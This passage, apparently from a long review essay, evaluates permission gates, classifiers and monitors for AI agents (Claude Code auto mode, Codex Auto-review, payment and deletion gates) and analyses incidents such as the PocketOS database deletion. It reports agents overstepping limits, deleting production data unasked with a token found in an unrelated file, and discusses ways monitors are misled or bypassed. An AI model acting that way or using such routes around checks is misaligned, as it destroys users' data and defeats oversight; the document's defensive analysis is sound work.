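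By March 2026, 74.6% of the 788 attempts at the easiest level had succeeded. The policy at that level allowed almost any recipient and large amounts, and the gate approved 581 of the 586 calls that reached it. In most of the remaining attempts, the model had declined to propose a transfer. The 74.6% success rate therefore measures how often people persuaded the model when the gate blocked almost nothing. At the hardest level, under a strict policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

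How much that zero shows about the gate depends on what the strict policy allowed, and *Before the Tool Call* describes the policy in two incompatible ways. One passage describes it as "zero capabilities, $0 limit", which would block every transfer, as would disconnecting the agent from the payment system. Another describes it as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would make the zero more informative. The gate denied every call that reached it at this level, but that doesn't show which description is correct, because it could happen if the policy allowed nothing or if attackers requested only forbidden transfers.

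The contest did not measure utility. *Before the Tool Call* reports no legitimate transfers at the strict level, so we can't tell what share of honest customers the policy would have refused. Participants also chose their own level, so the groups may have differed in skill and persistence. A more useful comparison would keep one workable policy, switch the gate on and off at random, and count legitimate transfers as well as thefts.

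The author, Uchi Uchibeke, discloses having founded APort Technologies, which develops the gate and ran the contest. This is no reason to doubt the counts, but the contrast between 74.6% and zero helps market the gate, and it comes mostly from comparing a very loose policy with a very tight one. Uchibeke promised to release anonymised data with a later paper, which would let others check how the levels differed.

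### Checking where data may go

The previous gates check whether an action is allowed, but an allowed action can still reveal information that the recipient shouldn't have. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (August 2026) tested this with an agent that had to draft a product offer. The agent could see an invented customer's age, gender, income and occupation, but wasn't allowed to share them. In most sessions, planted text stated that the task required these details.

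Five models produced 120 draft calls, 60 of which contained at least one protected detail. Written instructions helped only partly. Even under the strictest wording, which told the model to ignore such claims, 8 of 30 calls contained protected details.

The proposed defence is a monitor that tracks the origin of data. The runtime labels each protected value with its source and its permitted purposes and destinations. Before a call runs, the monitor searches the arguments for those values and blocks the call if a value's label doesn't permit that use. It can also recognise derived values that a developer registered in advance. For example, if a program turns an income of 175,000 dollars into the category "premium", the monitor can allow "premium" in a loan application and block it in a marketing message.

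Dong and colleagues tested the monitor by replaying calls based on 12 of the recorded sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied the whole profile. In a set where only the occupation was at issue, it blocked nine forbidden calls and let through three permitted ones. The 120 original calls ran without the monitor, so the study doesn't compare live agents with and without it. The replay also assumed that every value had a correct label. The monitor doesn't recognise arbitrary paraphrases, so it would probably miss a call in which a model wrote "a customer in her forties" in place of the exact age.

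### Zeros by construction and measured zeros

Several of these experiments produced zeros, and they differ in how much they could have revealed. Leong (2026) is unusually explicit about this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The paper's October revision corrects the main claims of an earlier version. Leong built a gate for an agent that can delete files. The gate checks signatures on records in the agent's memory and limits each deletion to a folder named in a token that the model never sees.

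In 750 trials, Leong submitted records that were forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned, and the gate rejected all of them before any model ran. The program is written to reject any record whose signature does not match the expected one, so this result was guaranteed as long as the code worked. More trials of the same kind would add almost no information. Leong therefore describes the result as a test that the code works, not as an estimate of resistance to attackers.

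In other trials, models chose the arguments themselves. They made 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder, and none succeeded. The same calculation as for ScopeGate gives an upper bound of 3.5% on the success rate. It again treats the attempts as independent, although they came from three models and 16 planted texts. The most informative attempts were the 34 that used a file link inside the folder to reach something outside it. Leong's check follows the link first and denied all 34, whereas a simpler check that compares only the text of the file path would have allowed them.

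The same question can be put to each zero:

| Result | What a count above zero would have required |
|---|---|
| Leong: none of 750 bad records accepted | A programming error in the signature, expiry or reuse checks |
| Leong: none of 83 deletions outside the folder | A path that the check misread |
| Mellafe Zuvic: none of 29 adaptive attempts allowed | A value that the check misread |
| Zhang and colleagues: no forbidden changes with the gate on | A programming error, since the same rules did the blocking and the counting |
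| *Before the Tool Call*: none of 879 attempts succeeded | If the policy allowed nothing, a programming error or a way around the gate |

A reported zero can be even less informative. Leong also lists a set of 473 attacks, but 440 of them never reached the gate and were counted as failures by definition. The 33 that ran exposed a flaw in which a record dated in the future passed the check for expired records because its calculated age was negative. Such tests are worth running for the bugs they expose, even though their success rates mean little.

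Leong also found that the gate doesn't prevent planted text from misusing permissions the agent already has. When the text asked for a deletion inside the permitted folder, and the agent held a valid token for that folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The gate applied its policy correctly each time. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with a narrower range of damage.

### Rules, routes and customers outside the tests

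All these experiments test existing written rules. The airline benchmark comes with a policy document, and the researchers turned parts of it into code. A real airline also has unwritten rules, and a gate's success at enforcing the written ones doesn't show how many are missing. A gate that checks only account changes also can't enforce some written rules. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a telephone support policy tells the agent to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a repair and then check the result. The agent can skip the diagnosis without changing an account, so the gate has nothing to block.

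The test software also closes off routes around the gate. In the airline experiments, every tool call passes through one dispatcher, and the agent has no browser or shell to reach the database directly. Complete mediation is part of the set-up, so the results can't show whether a company has achieved it. In Leong's trials, three calls from a Gemini model named a code-execution tool that the gate didn't cover. The sandbox returned a dummy answer and ran nothing, but in a live system with such a tool, those calls would have bypassed the gate.

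The tests also don't use live traffic. Their designers decide how many customers ask for something forbidden, and the size of the gain depends heavily on that choice. On eight tasks picked for their many violations, Reddy and colleagues' gates raised success by 30 points instead of 12.4. The closest candidate they found for a second benchmark was a set of office tasks whose users rarely push the agent towards breaking a rule, and only one of the five gates they tried there ever fired. If gates fired in 2% of an airline's real conversations and raised success in those by the same 19.2 points, overall success would rise by about 0.4 points.

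## People and models as reviewers in coding agents

Coding agents write software and run commands to build and test it. They usually need a shell, and no gate can correctly predict what every shell command will do. At first, the companies that make these agents left the user to decide whether to allow an action. Until March 2026, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked before every file change and shell command by default, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. OpenAI's agent, Codex, asked only when it needed to act outside a restricted area of the machine. That March, Anthropic released an automatic alternative for Claude Code.

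### What users do with the prompts

A developer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug may get dozens of prompts, each asking them to approve or reject a command. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%, and neither post explains the rise.

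Many users bypass some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that begins with `python`, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, because the agent can write and run any Python program.

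OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, mention one settings file that always allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

Even users who read an approval prompt may not learn from it what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). One prompt asked about `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. Because the study covered only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often automatic approval leads to damage.

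### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic concludes from the 97% approval rate that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The rate alone isn't enough to tell whether that conclusion is right.

Suppose two developers each get 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands. The first reads every prompt and rejects all 10 dangerous commands, plus 20 harmless ones that don't do the work the way she wants. The second rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second rejects only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous commands on average.

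The rate does set a ceiling. If a share *d* of prompts is dangerous and users reject a share *r* of all prompts, then

share of dangerous prompts caught ≤ *r* / *d*,

with equality only if every rejected prompt was dangerous. With *r* at 3%, users would catch at most 30% of dangerous prompts if one prompt in ten were dangerous. If one in a hundred is, the ceiling is above 100% and the approval rate tells us nothing about attention. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and OpenAI presents that as good news.

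Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they don't approve everything. But a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, so users can be expected to reject plans more often than other requests, even if they read both with equal care.

### One dangerous command per tester

A better test is to plant a command known to be dangerous and see who stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did.

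Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic reviewer in Claude Code. It published both totals and the number of cases in which only one of the two blocked the command. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

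Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. They might have done better with only a handful of prompts each, since attention seems to fall with repetition. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing people who saw it early with people who saw it late. If the fastest clickers got through the most prompts, the late group would include more of them, which would explain some of the decline. Still, the decline fits earlier research. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites work showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings over time, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from studies of permission prompts that a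 prompt doesn't ensure users understand the request.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a gate that asks more often can therefore be less safe. For example, suppose an agent proposes 10 dangerous actions and reviewers stop them at the two rates from Anthropic's study, 5% when tired and 17% when fresh. A gate that asks about everything tires its reviewer, who stops 0.5 of the 10 on average. A gate that asks rarely might recognise only 6 of the 10, but a fresh reviewer stops about one of those. Both gates let most of the dangerous actions through, which is the stronger argument for not relying on this kind of review at all.

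The study has serious limits. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to refuse a command and may well have read less carefully than a developer whose customer database was at risk. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The post also gives no rate of false blocks for this experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic was also testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The 13.6% is good evidence that people click through prompts in conditions like these, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so at work.

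Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose auto mode may give their agents different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag, so they aren't rates of harm per session.

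### How auto mode decides

Suppose a user types "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches (separate lines of work on the same code) on the team's shared server and proposes a command to delete several. Anthropic gives this as a real case from its incident log. In auto mode, Claude Code handles a proposed action as follows:

1. It applies the fixed "deny" and "ask" rules first.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run without review. So do commands that match a narrow "allow" rule written by the user. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, including the `python` kind.
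3. Edits to most files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
4. Anything else goes to the classifier, a separate language model. The branch deletion is a shell command, so it ends up here. The classifier first gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to block if in doubt.
5. If that answer is "block", the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Here it should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.
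6. The agent receives the refusal and the reason in place of a result, with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the block.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it stops.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and all tool results. The agent might write "the user already approved this" when the user hadn't, and the classifier could wrongly allow the action if it read that sentence. Removing tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page. If such an instruction leads the agent to try to send passwords to an unknown address, the classifier can block the action because the user never asked for it.

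Without the removed text, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included the text, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions. Anthropic also tried removing the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

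A second defence scans tool results for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning, but the agent still reads the text.

A specific enough request from the user can override many of the classifier's rules. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. A few rules, such as the one against sending private data outside, hold whatever the user says in the conversation. When Anthropic's server is reviewing the actions, auto mode blocks any action for which the server returns no verdict, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

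### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by employees, which Anthropic used to measure the rate of false blocks. The second was 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. For the third, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real calls (10,000) | Missed, real overeager actions (52) | Missed, synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
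|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to a force-push.

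Seventeen per cent of 52 is nine actions, which is a small number to base a rate on. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, due to the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p* = 9/52 this gives 9% to 30%, so the classifier might miss anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three such actions. The same formula gives 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic leaks, but that narrower range applies only to the kind of leaks Anthropic generated.

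The 52 actions also come only from sessions in which an employee denied the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to catch too.

Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes, because safe actions far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. At these rates, auto mode would correctly block about 8 calls and wrongly block about 40. This is tolerable because a false block usually leads to just one retry. It would be less tolerable if each one interrupted a person, who would soon learn that the alarms are usually false.

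Anthropic acknowledges auto mode's misses, calling it a big improvement for people who had switched prompts off but "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

### What outside tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation, reported much worse results. It used 128 requests for server administration tasks in which the goal was clear but the target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. This was partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never reviews. When the usual command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked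 31.9% of the authorized ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. That seems right, since auto mode's main weakness is judging what the user agreed to, and these tasks test almost nothing else. A user who gives vague instructions about shared servers should expect a figure closer to theirs than to Anthropic's.

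In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how auto mode handles commands with hidden effects. For example, `make clean` could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. They built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. Without an approval step, 71.6% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under auto mode. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 19.7% and 14.8%.

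These numbers reflect auto mode's design more than the product customers use, because Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on an OpenAI model and used an open model as the agent. The runs without approval also used different agent software. The team made a better-controlled comparison inside Claude Code by replacing auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, and keeping the same two models. Harm on the 102 tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

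Caper runs each command in a sealed container with the network off and gives a model a summary of what changed. If the model rejects the changes, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. This solves the `make clean` problem, since the summary lists the deleted files. It doesn't help with a payment or an email, which restoring a container can't undo. A malicious tool could also detect the container and delay any harmful action, an attack Wu and colleagues didn't test.

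Anthropic commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures include some attacks that Anthropic never saw.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded against its three latest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about auto mode, though, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average even with permission checks off, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. A reviewer's effect is clearer for the OpenAI model in the test. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with a version of Codex's automatic reviewer that OpenAI has since replaced.

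The zero does not hold in general. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher published a working attack on auto mode later in August, though it was tried in only a few runs.

### Codex reviews requests to leave the sandbox

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands, without network access. It requests approval only for actions that exceed those limits. Its Auto-review feature sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of a person.

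Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. A person therefore had to step in 3 times instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer stops. The ratio will differ with a tighter sandbox or other kinds of work.

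OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and tool calls with their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can therefore check where "job abc123" came from. However, it is also exposed to any text an attacker planted in a tool's output and to the agent's explanation of why the action is fine. Nobody seems to have compared the two designs on the same actions with the same model.

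Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may deny it again.

OpenAI's published results are mixed in what they measure:

- Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely annoys users. If some of them had clicked "yes" to something dangerous, agreeing with them would count as a success here.
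- It denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.
- It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, the figure is 90.2%. OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious.
- On the hard part of a test set called MonitoringBench, it scored 96.1%. A run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so the rejected action needn't be the harmful one.

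Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreaching cases, but this figure can't be compared with auto mode's 17% because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real. Trębacz and colleagues also don't give the number of cases, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals for their figures.

Auto-review's developers report that their own testers misled it into approving commands, and they don't expect such a system to provide "deterministic guarantees". It also doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. Such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

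### Fixed rules beneath the model

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, published *Auto mode for Claude Code* on the day auto mode was released. He argued that AI-based defences can't be trusted against prompt injection because they are non-deterministic. He wants coding agents to run by default in a sandbox with fixed rules that limit access to files and network connections. He also noticed that auto mode would install the packages a project already lists, even if an attacker had just taken one over.

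In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) changes part of his view because of the August data. He now accepts that a model reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that auto mode let through, and asks for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a data-stealing tool before running the tests.

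The companies mostly agree that fixed rules should come first. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a second gate" behind the permission rules, and tells organisations to use deny rules for anything that must never run. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox before they teach the reviewer to approve more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing also reduces permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The companies still disagree about the default, since Codex starts in a sandbox and Claude Code offers its own as an option. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take work to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation.

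Fixed rules about commands also have gaps. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with `git push` won't match `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing. Many of developers' concerns don't fit a command pattern at all. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that developers write for Claude Code in plain English with what its permission settings can enforce. An automatic count found that the settings covered 16.6% of the rules, and a check against human labels suggests that even this is too high. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on the contents of a file, which permission patterns don't check. A model can at least try to apply such a rule. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the agent writes it, but it can't recognise a secret either.

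Auto mode has spread since August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. The classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default instead of Sonnet 4.6, so the error rates from the first tests may no longer apply.

Auto mode's default policy has also changed. The list that Willison copied in March blocked pushes directly to a project's main branch because they bypass review by colleagues. According to Anthropic's current guide, auto mode now allows them. A team that relied on the old default would have lost that check in a software update. It could have kept the check by configuring its code host to refuse direct pushes, which works regardless of what the agent types or which model reviews it.

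## Incidents in which no gate stood on the route taken

Protections on a server can also miss some routes. In April 2026, the hosting company Railway waited 48 hours before removing stored data, but only if customers deleted it on the company's website. When a program sent the same request through Railway's API, the interface for other software, Railway removed the data at once. A coding agent used the API and deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

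### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the day after it happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the disk where a Railway service stores its data.

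To do that, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that Railway accepts as proof of authority. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account, including `volumeDelete`. The agent used a single shell command to send the token and the volume's identifier to Railway, which deleted the volume. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

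The volume held PocketOS's production data, the live records its customers relied on. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

Like other policy-permissive tools, Railway's API carried out the request because the token was genuine and the request was well-formed, so the agent didn't have to break any control at Railway.

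### Where Crane and Railway disagree

Abdelwahab gave Railway's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab reproduce the same command, so the route isn't in dispute, but they disagree about the token and the backups.

Crane writes that Railway customers can't limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root" and can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which customers can narrow further to one environment, and that Crane's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. His reply corrects Crane on environments and projects but not on operations. Apart from a system for third-party apps, none of the options he lists would let a token change domains while preventing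 it from deleting volumes.

Crane also believed the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable on the website, and Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up any. Railway recovered the data, as Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

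Cooper says the recovery took 30 minutes from when he and Crane connected. In a post, Crane complains of going more than 30 hours without an answer. Both can be true because the figures measure different intervals. But the post also quotes a reply from Cooper to Crane's first public message, so it isn't clear why they didn't connect sooner.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it listed the rules it had violated. Crane presents this as the agent "on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. When asked about a mistake, a language model generates a plausible answer from the text it has been given, which here probably included the rules, the command and the complaint. It has no separate record of the computation that produced the command. The agent wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect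 only staging. That may be accurate, but it might have written the same sentence if the cause had been different.

Abdelwahab's explanation, that the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, is also inferred from the agent's actions. The command and Railway's response to it are much firmer evidence, and they are enough to work out which checks could have stopped the call.

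### Which checks would have stopped the call

Written instructions, both in Cursor's standard prompt and in PocketOS's own project rules, didn't prevent the deletion. The rule the agent quoted forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on the version history of code. Deleting a disk at a hosting company isn't a git command, so the rule as written may not have covered it. A broader rule might have made the deletion less likely, but it couldn't have blocked the call once the model had proposed it.

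An approval prompt in the editor could have stopped the command. According to Cursor's documentation from May 2026, terminal commands need the user's approval by default, but users can turn this off. Cursor's sandbox also blocks network access by default, though Cursor says commands on the user's approved list run outside it. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says which settings PocketOS used. If the prompts were on and the command wasn't on the approved list, somebody must have approved it.

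That person would have had little information to judge by, because the command identified the volume by a string beginning `3d2c42fb` and didn't mention production. The name `volumeDelete` was a clue, but the testers in Anthropic's study approved most commands that were clearly dangerous.

Later versions of Cursor default to a mode called Auto-review, which sends commands to a language model if they aren't on the approved list and can't run in the sandbox. The model checks, among other things, whether the command fits what the user wanted. This check could well have blocked a deletion that nobody requested, but Cursor describes its modes as "best-effort guardrails", not a hard boundary.

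Suppose PocketOS had registered a tool called `delete_volume` and put a gate such as ScopeGate in front of it. The gate would have blocked the tool from deleting any production volume, but the agent could still have deleted the volume from the shell, because shell commands don't pass through that tool. A gate in front of the shell would have received the command. But a rule that blocked deletions by Railway's own command-line program would have missed it, because the agent used a general program for sending web requests. Allowing only a short list of shell commands would have stopped the deletion, and would also have blocked much of a coding agent's ordinary work.

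Railway's own server of tools for agents has the same limit, so Abdelwahab's claim that its predefined tools make it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" can apply only to calls that go through the server. Users log in through a browser and the server issues short-lived tokens, so it leaves no token on the disk for an agent to find. That would have mattered here, although the server doesn't remove tokens already on the disk.

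If the token had been able to change only domains, Railway would have refused the deletion call whichever program sent it. The narrower tokens that Railway did offer might not have helped. Web domains usually point to the live system, so a token for managing them may need access to the production environment, and a token with full access to that environment would presumably have allowed the deletion. Even a token limited to domains helps only if the agent can't find a broader one in another file.

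A check inside Railway would have covered the shell, the tool server and every other program that uses the API, since they all send their deletion requests to Railway. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, and his examples are typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't work, because an agent can do that as easily as a person. A text message to Crane's phone probably would have prevented the deletion, since he wasn't expecting to delete anything. Email is safe only if the agent can't read the inbox.

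Railway could also look up facts that the command left out, such as whether a running service was using the volume. A fixed rule against deleting a volume in use would have stopped this call without anyone's approval. But customers would then have had to detach a volume before deleting it, and an agent with an unrestricted token might have been able to do that too.

### What Railway changed

Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API without the delayed deletion. Railway's staff already knew about the difference. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, describes the loss of a production database through the same call. The customer had two volumes attached to one database and deleted the wrong one; the post doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour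 window applied only to the website and that the API "bypasses this safeguard". The employee also quoted API documentation that warned of permanent deletion.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway made `volumeDelete` wait 48 hours as well and let customers undo it during that time. It also delayed the deletion of backups. An earlier post by Abdelwahab describes the software that schedules a volume for later deletion, so Railway already had most of what it needed.

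The delay isn't a gate, because a valid token can still start a deletion without Railway checking that the principal wants it. But the data survives for two days, which would have been plenty of time for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes. The delay would help less if nobody looked at the volume for a week.

A delay also protects data only if callers can't skip it. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a support thread from August, a customer assumed a deletion had failed because Railway's software reported success while the volume stayed on the list. An automated reply from Railway said that the delay "cannot be shortened" and that its staff couldn't speed it up, so an agent with a powerful token shouldn't be able to either.

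Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is fair for `volumeDelete`, but customers can lose data in other ways. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for help after a command to the database itself deleted its tables. The volume was still there, so a delay on deleting volumes made no difference.

Railway also promised to revisit how customers choose a token's scope. It promoted Guardrails, a feature that lets a team's administrators disable certain actions for other members. When Abdelwahab's post appeared, Guardrails had two policies, which covered creating public web domains and opening a kind of public network connection, so neither would have blocked the deletion.

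### The Kiro outage and the Replit deletion

The agent at PocketOS had to find a token, but an agent at Amazon already had the permissions of the engineer using it, according to press reports. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds, from the same Financial Times report, that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

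Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the misconfigured role, or set of permissions, could have had the same result with any other tool or with a person typing the commands. It also said that the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

These explanations are compatible. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and if Kiro had the same permissions, it could delete the environment without anyone else's consent. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that prompt goes to the person using the agent, who in this case had let it make the changes. Nobody else checked them, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. This is a gate with a human verifier if colleagues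 review each change, but if they only review who gets access, an agent that inherits the access can still delete the environment.

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree more about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon agent. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute is partly about which division it happened in.

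In a simpler case from July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a company that builds and hosts apps, destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, according to *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, a second-hand account by the blogger danilchenko. A code freeze is an instruction to leave the system alone, and apparently nothing in the software enforced this one. AI laboratories have also left routes open. In 2026, some disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems over the network during tests.

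### Why incident reports can't give a rate

A single incident can prove that a route exists. The PocketOS deletion showed that anyone with such a token could delete a live database in one call, and a thousand more cases wouldn't have made that any more certain. How often agents take such routes is a different matter, because

published incidents = agent sessions × incidents per session × share of incidents published,

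and incident reports supply only the number on the left. danilchenko counts four wiped production systems in ten months. There may have been only those four, or there may have been 400, with one in a hundred made public. Even 400 would be a low rate over 100 million sessions (four per million) and an alarming one over 10,000 (4%).

The publicity an incident gets depends on more than the damage. Crane and antjanlaban each reported losing a production database through the same call, but Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while antjanlaban's got one reply. Railway restored Crane's data, but its employee told antjanlaban that the deletion was permanent and didn't mention disaster backups.

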